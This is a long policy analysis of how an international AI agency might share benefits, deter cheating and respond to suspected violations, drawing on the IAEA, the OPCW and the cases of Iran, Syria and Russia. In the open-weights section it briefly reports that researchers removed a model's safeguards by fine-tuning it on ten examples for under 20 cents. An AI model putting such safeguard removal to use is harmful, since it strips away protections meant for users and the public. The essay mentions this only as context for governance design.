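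*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which earlier studies had left out. It linked help with the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel) to a higher risk of nuclear proliferation. Most of the agency's work on cancer treatment and farming falls outside that category.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is more reassuring. It found that countries building or running power reactors were not significantly more likely than other countries to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

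These findings can all be true, because the researchers measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, Brown and Kaplow looked at one agency's aid, and Miller looked at reactors that make electricity. CIRUS made no electricity, though India was also building power reactors by 1974. Countries that already want a bomb may seek more agreements, which would make aid look more dangerous than it is. But so few countries have built a bomb that a statistical test could easily miss a real effect.

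Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller, using the case of Yugoslavia to argue that civilian cooperation may often have held back developing countries' ability to build weapons.

The absolute risk could also be fairly small even if the relative effect is large. Suppose a country has a 0.3% chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and aid doubles it. The chance that the country starts a programme within 20 years is then about 11%, compared with 6% without aid. A supplier might accept that increase for one recipient but not for fifty.

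The nuclear results apply only partly to AI. A country with a power reactor still needs a separate plant to extract plutonium or enrich uranium for a weapon, and inspectors can look for that plant. AI chips could be riskier to share than reactors because the same chips can train a medical model or a forbidden one, with no extra facility for inspectors to find. Sharing access to a hosted model is probably safer than sharing chips or reactors, although the recipient could use the model's answers to train a smaller one.

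Miller's explanation is more useful here than his statistics. He thinks nuclear energy programmes have political effects that offset the technical help they give towards building a weapon. Foreign purchases, visible reactors and safeguards give intelligence agencies more chances to notice a weapons programme, and a country that relies on foreign suppliers has more to lose from sanctions. He attributes these effects largely to governments that feared proliferation and acted to prevent it. A supplier that shipped AI chips without inspection rights would provide the technical help without gaining better detection or a stronger threat of sanctions.

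An AI agency should therefore attach inspection rights to every delivery, and those rights should continue if the recipient leaves the treaty. It should also limit the size of each delivery. A gift of 1,000 H100s would be fairly safe under a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not under one of 10²⁴, which those chips could reach in 29 days. Courses can teach people to run and adapt models without teaching them to train a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with digital infrastructure and applications for development, which they consider promising and low-risk.

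### When the threat of losing benefits deters cheating

A government that is thinking of cheating will compare what it would gain with what it might lose. Let G be the gain from cheating and p the chance of getting caught. Let V be the value of the benefits that suppliers would then withdraw, and S the value of any other penalties, such as sanctions. If the government keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it, cheating is worth G − p(V + S) on average compared with complying. The threat therefore deters cheating only if:

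p(V + S) > G

The table uses invented numbers, with a 50% chance of getting caught.

| Withdrawable benefits (V) | Other penalties (S) | Gain from cheating (G) | Expected loss, p(V + S) | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 40 | 15 | No |
| 90 | 0 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| 90 | 0 | 50 | 45 | No |

In the last row, sharing raises the gain from cheating from 40 to 50, which could happen if a supplier provided engineers or training methods that made a secret project easier. If each unit of benefits adds 0.1 to G, the benefits must be worth more than 100 to deter cheating, compared with 80 if they add nothing. If each unit adds 0.5 or more, no amount of sharing is enough. Chips a country already has are the worst case, because they add to G but not to V.

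The expected loss also depends on whether suppliers carry out the threat. If they withdrew benefits in only half of proven cases, benefits of 90 would create an expected loss of 22.5. False accusations also weaken the threat, because a government that might lose its benefits anyway has less reason to comply. If honest members lost their benefits 5% of the time, the difference in expected loss between cheating and complying would fall from 45 to 40.5, which is barely enough to deter cheating.

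Catching violations early deters cheating more than offering larger benefits does. If inspectors can stop a forbidden training run before it produces a useful model, the cheater loses its gain as well as its benefits. Deterrence then requires p(V + S) to exceed (1 − p)G, so benefits of just over 40 are enough, half of what the first formula requires. This is a strong argument for funding continuous monitoring before larger benefits.

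In 2006 and 2007 the IAEA's board withheld aid from Iran over its nuclear programme, refusing or suspending some of the country's technical cooperation projects. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* reports that Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela were among the countries that complained of political manipulation. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation. Iran continued to enrich uranium. This is unsurprising, because the agency gives each country so little aid that what Iran stood to lose was tiny compared with the value its leaders placed on enrichment.

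The same problem would arise with the United States and China. Neither would give up a possible lead in AI to keep a subsidy, so deterring them would require a high chance of detection and penalties other than lost benefits. For a country with no frontier developer, G is smaller, and a well-chosen package of benefits might be enough to deter it. But nobody can measure G, and a government that fears for its survival may estimate it to be far higher than outsiders expect.

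### When sharing calms a race and when it makes one worse

Sharing also changes how close rivals are to each other. People often assume that a close race is the most dangerous kind, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, show that this isn't always so. In their model, two states compete to deploy a powerful and risky technology:

1. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, it has some chance of moving up a level.
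2. Each state then waits or deploys. Choosing a more powerful version raises a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both.
3. Extra knowledge makes a version of the same power safer. At level 3, a state can deploy with no risk.
4. The winner gets 0, and the loser gets −e. A disaster gives both states −1.

The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how much each state would mind losing. When e is close to 1, losing is almost as bad as disaster.

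Stafford and colleagues compare a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. The difference depends on enmity and on how well the weaker, level 1 technology works, measured by L, the chance that deploying it ends the race. The table also uses d, the chance of disaster when a state deploys a version one level below its best.

| e × L | What the state at level 1 does | Effect of catching up |
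|---|---|---|
| No more than 2d | Waits, as its rival does, until the technology is safe | None, because there is no risk either way |
| Above 2d, up to a higher threshold | Waits, but deploys if it catches up | Risk rises |
| Above the higher threshold | Deploys at once | Risk falls |

In one illustration, a lagging state using the best technology it has runs an 11% chance of disaster with each attempt, while a state that has caught up can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance. A capable laggard that hates losing will take the 11% risk, so helping it catch up makes everyone safer. But a laggard that is too weak to win, or doesn't greatly mind losing, will stay out of the race, and helping it catch up adds another competitor.

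The results in the table hold when d is small, the risk at full power is moderate, and progress is either slow or fast enough. Stafford and colleagues found a similar pattern in calculations with many other values. In all of them, lowering enmity reduced the risk or left it unchanged.

Even sharing safety research can backfire, because states are more willing to use safer technology. In an example with enmity of 0.3, a laggard would stay out of the race as long as its best technology had more than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. An improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would lead it to join. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a large difference, though they don't claim that sharing it is usually harmful.

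Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a desperate laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. Their general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict those choices. Governments may behave differently from players in a game, but the result makes it harder to dismiss reckless laggards as a product of the mathematical models.

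*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a companion draft, models the bargain at the centre of an AI treaty. The leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, both may return to racing permanently. When ordinary AI advances are valuable and the final prize is large, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little danger to keep sharing.

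In this model, sharing technology can also work where paying cash fails. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap grows until the leader no longer has a reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, so the leader has to keep its promise.

The advice to share only what a supplier can withdraw conflicts with the recipient's need for secure access. Hosted access, like cash, doesn't increase the recipient's own ability to build AI. The supplier can cut it off if the recipient cheats, but the recipient has no protection if the supplier changes its mind. A treaty could provide some protection through deposits, a reserve of models and a vote on the board, though none of these would reassure China as much as keeping its own developers.

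Stafford and Trager find that some deals survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example when the final prize is far off or accidents do serious harm. The result is encouraging for an agency with imperfect inspectors, but a government that expects superintelligence within a few years believes the prize is close.

Both models leave out prestige, which Hatz notes was important in the American and Soviet space race. A government that wants to be first won't be satisfied with a share of someone else's achievement. The models do suggest treating recipients differently, since sharing finished applications with a country that has no frontier developer should hardly affect the race, while sharing training methods with a country that is nearly able to compete could affect it a great deal.

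### One agency that promotes and polices

An agency that both monitors AI and shares its benefits might overlook violations to protect its own projects. The US Atomic Energy Commission raised a similar worry because, from 1954, it both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it was too easy on the industry it was trying to build. In 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the commission, gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research to another body.

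The IAEA still has both duties, monitoring and sharing. Patrick Roberts, who examined whether its safeguards could cope with the growth of nuclear power, writes that conflicting goals within the agency sometimes slow its adoption of new inspection tools. He adds that it isn't clear whether technical help, safety or preventing military use should come first.

Yet many members think the IAEA has favoured inspection over sharing nuclear technology. Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* argues that governments have emphasised inspection so much that some countries in the Global South have distanced themselves from the agency. The IAEA also has much less reason to protect an industry than the US Atomic Energy Commission had, because it doesn't license reactors or answer for a national energy programme. Its board has also found Iran in breach of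 its safeguards obligations, which would be hard to explain if the agency always favoured the countries it helps.

An AI agency might have a stronger conflict of interest. If it ran a shared data centre or developed its own models, as Belfield envisages it eventually doing, it would have to inspect itself. If it were funded by a fee for each registered chip, it would earn more as members bought more chips. Staff who arranged benefits would also want their projects to continue after an unfavourable inspection report.

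Splitting the agency in two, as Congress did, would remove much of this conflict. But countries that join for the benefits might then join only the body that provides them. A workable compromise is two organisations under one treaty, with separate heads, staff and budgets. The benefits body could supply only members that held a current certificate from the inspectors, and it would have no say in who received one. It would pass its records of chips and computing time to the inspectors, who might notice unusual use. The inspectors would not share what they learned about members' secrets with the benefits body. Outside auditors would have to inspect any computers the agency itself owned.

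### Why recipients resent unequal rights

Stafford and Trager describe how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Non-aligned countries and some of the superpowers' allies objected to a permanent division between states that could have the weapons and states that could not, and they demanded something in return. Negotiators added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

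Historians disagree about how sincere this bargain was. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who argues that in 1968 the United States was not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. They also cite Gibbons, who found that the prospect of nuclear technology did persuade some states to join. This worked partly because most major suppliers began to demand non-proliferation commitments after India's nuclear test.

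Poorer countries have objected bluntly to unequal rights. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Unequal rights can also weaken monitoring. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil refused to accept further restrictions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. It still has no Additional Protocol, so inspectors have less access there than in countries that have one.

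Similar complaints about AI have begun. Wiaterek and Snoeij, researchers who don't speak for any government, object that people who talk of "benefits" seem to ignore the "extractive roots" of AI companies' profits. They say that countries outside the rich world want control over AI and want their own AI economies. They point to outer space, where the UN called for exploration to benefit everyone but poorer countries have gained little.

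The best reply is that equal access to something dangerous doesn't make anyone safer. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although roughly 40 could build them, and few people would prefer a fairer world with 40 nuclear powers. That reply is weaker for AI, because a country without nuclear weapons can still have hospitals and industries as good as anyone's, while a country that gives up frontier AI may also give up a large part of its future economy.

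If every country had the same FLOP limit, companies that had already trained models above it would still have an advantage, because they would keep those models. To make up for this, the treaty could require them to offer members access to the models on equal terms. The leading states should admit inspectors before asking other states to. Recipients should have enough votes to influence the limits and the tests, though probably not enough to block an inspection. The treaty could set a date for reviewing any special rights, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament has no deadline and has caused decades of complaint.

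### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models give recipients the independence that hosted access denies them, but they also end the supplier's control.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* for keeping open-weight models available. He begins with the uneven spread of AI computing, citing a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI uses. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A country with neither chips nor money can still download a small model, adapt it to local needs and keep its citizens' data at home.

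Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative would move risky activity to smuggled chips, foreign clouds or unapproved tools, which are harder to monitor. He cites an American case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, and a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions on chips and chatbots, but not that publishing the weights of a dangerous model would lead to less harm.

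Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's service, for less than 20 cents. But a company that hosts a model can close the attacker's account and fix the service, whereas it can't fix the copies once it has published the weights. Gomes accepts that the openness that gives countries independence also lets people remove safeguards.

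Gomes proposes controlling the chips instead of the model weights. Chips could report what they were running and limit large unapproved jobs, so countries could have the weights without escaping supervision. This might work for large models on new chips, if the security features can withstand attack by a state. It would do little about the compressed models that people already run on ordinary computers, as Gomes notes.

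When open models quickly catch up with the best closed ones, dangerous abilities spread soon after they first appear. Suppliers also lose leverage, because the only benefit they can withdraw is the difference between their hosted model and the best free one. If that difference is worth 30 instead of 90, the threat in the earlier example no longer deters cheating. In January 2025, despite American restrictions on chip exports, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that it claimed could rival the leading closed systems. The lag between closed and open models varies between tasks and changes with each release, so an agency should measure it regularly, particularly for tasks such as cyberattacks.

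A treaty could allow most open models and still stop the most dangerous ones. Before a developer published a powerful model, testers would remove its safeguards and fine-tune it for harmful tasks, as a malicious user would. If the model then gave little help with those tasks beyond what people could already get, the developer could publish it. Otherwise, members would get hosted access with a guarantee against being cut off, and the agency would test the model again after a year, when defenders might have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit.

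The rule would fail if a capable developer outside the treaty published its weights. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a country that won't join, but they can't stop its developers from giving a model away. This risk is one of the strongest reasons to bring both the United States and China into any agreement, even on terms that smaller members think are too generous.

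## Responding to a suspected violation

Inspectors will rarely see a violation directly. They are more likely to find a discrepancy, such as a missing server or a weight snapshot that matches no declared job. Someone then has to decide whether it is a mistake or a breach, possibly when a forbidden training run is only days from finishing.

### From an anomaly to a penalty

The nuclear and chemical treaties follow roughly the same sequence of steps when a violation is suspected. The table gives times from their rules and past cases. The last column is a rough judgement of how quickly an AI agency would need to act.

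| Step | Who decides | How long it takes | How a state can block it | Target for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The agency's staff | No fixed limit | Slow or partial answers | 1 day |
| Clarification | Staff, or a member that asks formally | 10 days for a reply under the chemical convention; about seven years in Iran's case | Answers that explain nothing | 3 days |
| Special inspection | The IAEA's head or board; any member under the chemical convention | Up to five days before entry under the chemical convention | Refusing entry | 2 days |
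| Finding | The board | No deadline | Persuading members to delay or vote no | 3 days |
| Referral | The board | 15 months after the finding on Iran | Persuading members to defer the vote | Automatic |
| Penalty | The members or the UN Security Council | Four years after the attacks in Syria's case | A veto in the Security Council | Agreed in advance |
| Return to compliance | Usually whoever imposed the penalty | Five years in Syria's case | Dispute over whether the state has done enough | Conditions set in advance |

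The IAEA can move faster than it did with Iran. North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The AI targets add up to nine days, so if inspectors noticed a 29-day run at its halfway point, governments would have about five days left to respond. A treaty could gain time by requiring the operator to pause the disputed chips once clarification begins. Training can restart from a saved checkpoint, so an innocent developer would lose time but not the model. If the operator refused to pause, inspectors could go straight to the site.

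### Most first alarms would be false

Suppose the agency monitors 1,000 site-years (one site for one year is one site-year) in which operators obey the rules, and five in which they cheat. Its checks detect 90% of violations and wrongly raise an alarm in 2% of the compliant site-years:

true alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

Only about 18% of the alarms are real, so an agency that made a public accusation after every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. At the 5% false-alarm rate that the IAEA's statistical tests allow, it would face 50 false alarms.

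Clarification therefore has to work as a second test. The next table assumes that this test also confirms 90% of real violations.

| Stage | Violations still flagged | Innocent cases still flagged | Chance that a flagged case is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 4.5 | 20 | 18% |
| Second check on independent evidence, with a 2% false-alarm rate | 4.05 | 0.4 | 91% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 4.05 | 10 | 29% |

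The second check is much less useful if the same fault can mislead both checks. If a power probe raised the alarm, inspectors should examine the chips or the job logs instead of replaying the probe's recording. They should also work privately, so that an operator can admit to a late repair record without causing a diplomatic incident. The second check lets one more violation in ten escape, so for a while the agency should make more frequent visits to the sites it clears.

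Pausing chips after every alarm would also be expensive. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 30,000 chips for three days costs about $4.3 million. Twenty false alarms would cost about $86 million, roughly half the IAEA's annual spending on safeguards. A one-day query before any pause would probably catch many of the false alarms caused by simple errors.

Some cases will stay ambiguous. The IAEA can report that it cannot verify something, without accusing the state of a violation or clearing it. An AI agency should have the same option, and its treaty could provide for mild, reversible measures in such cases, such as more inspections and a hold on new chips.

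### Iran: a finding, air strikes and a late referral

The IAEA had been asking Iran since 2018 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

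The IAEA board needed another vote to report Iran to the Security Council. Under the agency's Statute the board "shall" report a breach, but it deferred doing so three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

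The previous referral, in 2006, had more effect. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions, and they returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody outside Iran knows how much survived in total, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. A new war began in February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Hürriyet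 Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility.

Iran blames the attacks for its non-compliance and says it can't give inspectors safe access to the bombed plants. That is a reasonable point about the plants, but it doesn't explain the uranium traces, which led to the finding before the attacks began. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also left the agency knowing less about the uranium. Bombing a data centre could have a similar result, because it would destroy the chips but copies of the model might be anywhere.

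### Syria: vetoes, a mild penalty and a new government

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW suspected about 100 more locations, according to AP (2026). Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later blamed Syrian forces for three chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015. In February 2017, nine of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a resolution that would reportedly have imposed sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed it (UN News, *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons*, 2017).

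More attacks followed in March and April 2017. In an October report, the investigators blamed Syria for the April attack, which used the nerve agent sarin. In November, Russia blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.

No country has a veto in the OPCW, so its members were able to give its own staff the job of identifying attackers in June 2018. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) sets out what happened next:

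1. In April 2020 the staff attributed the three March 2017 attacks to the Syrian air force.
2. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and related sites and to correct its earlier declaration.
3. In October the OPCW's head reported that Syria had done none of this.
4. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office.

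The OPCW had never imposed this penalty on a member before. The penalty publicly disgraced the Syrian government but did not take away anything it needed to keep its weapons.

Syria returned to compliance only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July.

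Under the OPCW's 2021 decision, Syria had to meet every demand before it got its rights back. In November 2025, the members let the Council decide whether to restore those rights on the basis of "any progress", but stated in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this set no precedent. An AI treaty should plan for changes of government, because a new government has more reason to cooperate if it can regain in stages the benefits its predecessor lost by cheating.

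### Russia: accusations without a formal finding

Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It also says Russia systematically uses riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). Russia denies using chemical weapons. The OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the Ukrainian front, but Ukraine is still asking the OPCW to identify who was responsible, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*.

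Other members have responded by voting Russia off the Executive Council. Russia lost its seat in 2023 by a single vote, and on 24 November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*). Its exclusion is an election result rather than a formal penalty, and it remains a member of the OPCW.

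Russia's envoy complains that countries in one military and political bloc now hold more than a third of the seats on the OPCW's Executive Council (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*). That is enough to block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. If American allies held that many seats on an AI agency's board, China would probably respond to every finding against it with the same complaint.

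### Failures to detect and failures to act

Inspectors failed to detect the weapons Syria had hidden, though better inspections might have found them. The veto of February 2017 was a failure to act. Investigators had already named Syrian forces, so better sensors would not have changed any votes. One kind of failure can also lead to the other, as it did when Russia ended the investigators' mandate in November 2017 and made later attacks harder to attribute.

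*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that the IAEA and the OPCW supply valuable evidence but that powerful states decide whether anyone enforces the rules. Wasil also expects compliance to vary with politics. He therefore thinks an AI agreement should aim to give safety research more time instead of trying to delay advanced AI forever. The cases support his conclusion about enforcement, and they suggest that negotiators should agree on penalties before they know who the violator will be.

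Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions and that this did not prevent the war. He thinks the 2015 deal might have prevented it, had it survived. He also describes a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors can establish most of the facts but not the decisive one. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. For AI, the missing fact might be whether a company had disabled a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research, and inspectors couldn't determine that by counting chips.

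The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that governments had time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent time for AI could be seconds or hours for some changes and months for others, but says nobody knows yet. If it is hours, no board will meet in time, and only safeguards already running at the site could help.

### How soon each penalty would work

The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for export controls, sanctions, visa bans and disruption of forbidden projects. An agency that shares benefits could also suspend those benefits. The timings in the table are rough judgements.

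| Penalty | When it could start | Effect on a training run already under way | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending hosted models and computing time | Within days | None, if the run uses the state's own chips | Ordinary users suffer first |
| Stopping money and training courses | At the next payment or course | None | Usually too small to matter |
| Stopping chip supply | At the next delivery | Almost none | Installed chips keep working |
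| Sanctions and visa bans | Weeks to years | Unlikely to stop it | They need many governments to cooperate |
| Disrupting the project | Days, once governments decide | Could stop it | Risk of war |

A chip embargo is the clearest example of a penalty that works too slowly to stop a training run already under way. Suppose a state starts a 96-day training run on 30,000 H100s and its suppliers stop selling it chips that day. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, it would lose about 36 chips before the run finished. The embargo would do much more damage over several years.

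Sanctions can be slow. Nine years passed between Iran's first referral to the UN Security Council and the 2015 nuclear deal. The threat of sanctions may deter a government that is deciding whether to cheat, but sanctions can't stop a prohibited training run that will finish in three weeks.

Disruption, which might mean a cyberattack, sabotage or an air strike, could be fast enough to stop a run. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress forbidden projects elsewhere. That is plausible for one large, known data centre in a weak state but less so for a scattered project, and the targeted country might retaliate. An enforced pause is safer, but it requires the host government's cooperation or chips that can be switched off remotely.

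### When the violator is the United States or China

None of these penalties would work well against the two leading powers. Both have vetoes in the Security Council and would have them under the draft halt agreement. A chip embargo would hurt them less than it would hurt countries with no chip industry, and no coalition could safely bomb either country's data centres.

A country that suspects a violation will most likely respond in kind. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Both countries said they would still respect the warhead limits, but neither could confirm this through inspections any longer. If China broke an AI limit, the United States would probably resume the training that the treaty forbids, and the treaty might not survive.

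Verification could still give other states early warning. If inspectors reported a violation two weeks before a training run finished, the rival government could demand talks, protect its networks and prepare its own response. Smaller countries could secure their power grids and hospitals, and the Netherlands or Japan could withhold chip-making equipment. Two weeks is probably too short to negotiate a settlement, but a covert run on 10,000 chips takes more than nine months, which could leave enough time.

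Early warning might instead provoke the race or attack it was meant to prevent. Israel struck Iran the day after the IAEA's finding, though the finding may not have caused the strike. But without an agency, the United States and China would each act on their own intelligence, which the other could neither see nor correct. A false alarm between the two would be the most dangerous kind, so inspectors should finish the second check before the agency tells other members.

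Members without a vote also need to be warned. While the IAEA's board was delaying its decision to refer Iran, the agency's head could still report that inspectors had no access. An AI treaty should give its chief inspector the same freedom and require that all members receive the facts at the same time. The founders' veto in the draft halt agreement should not cover the technical staff's reports.
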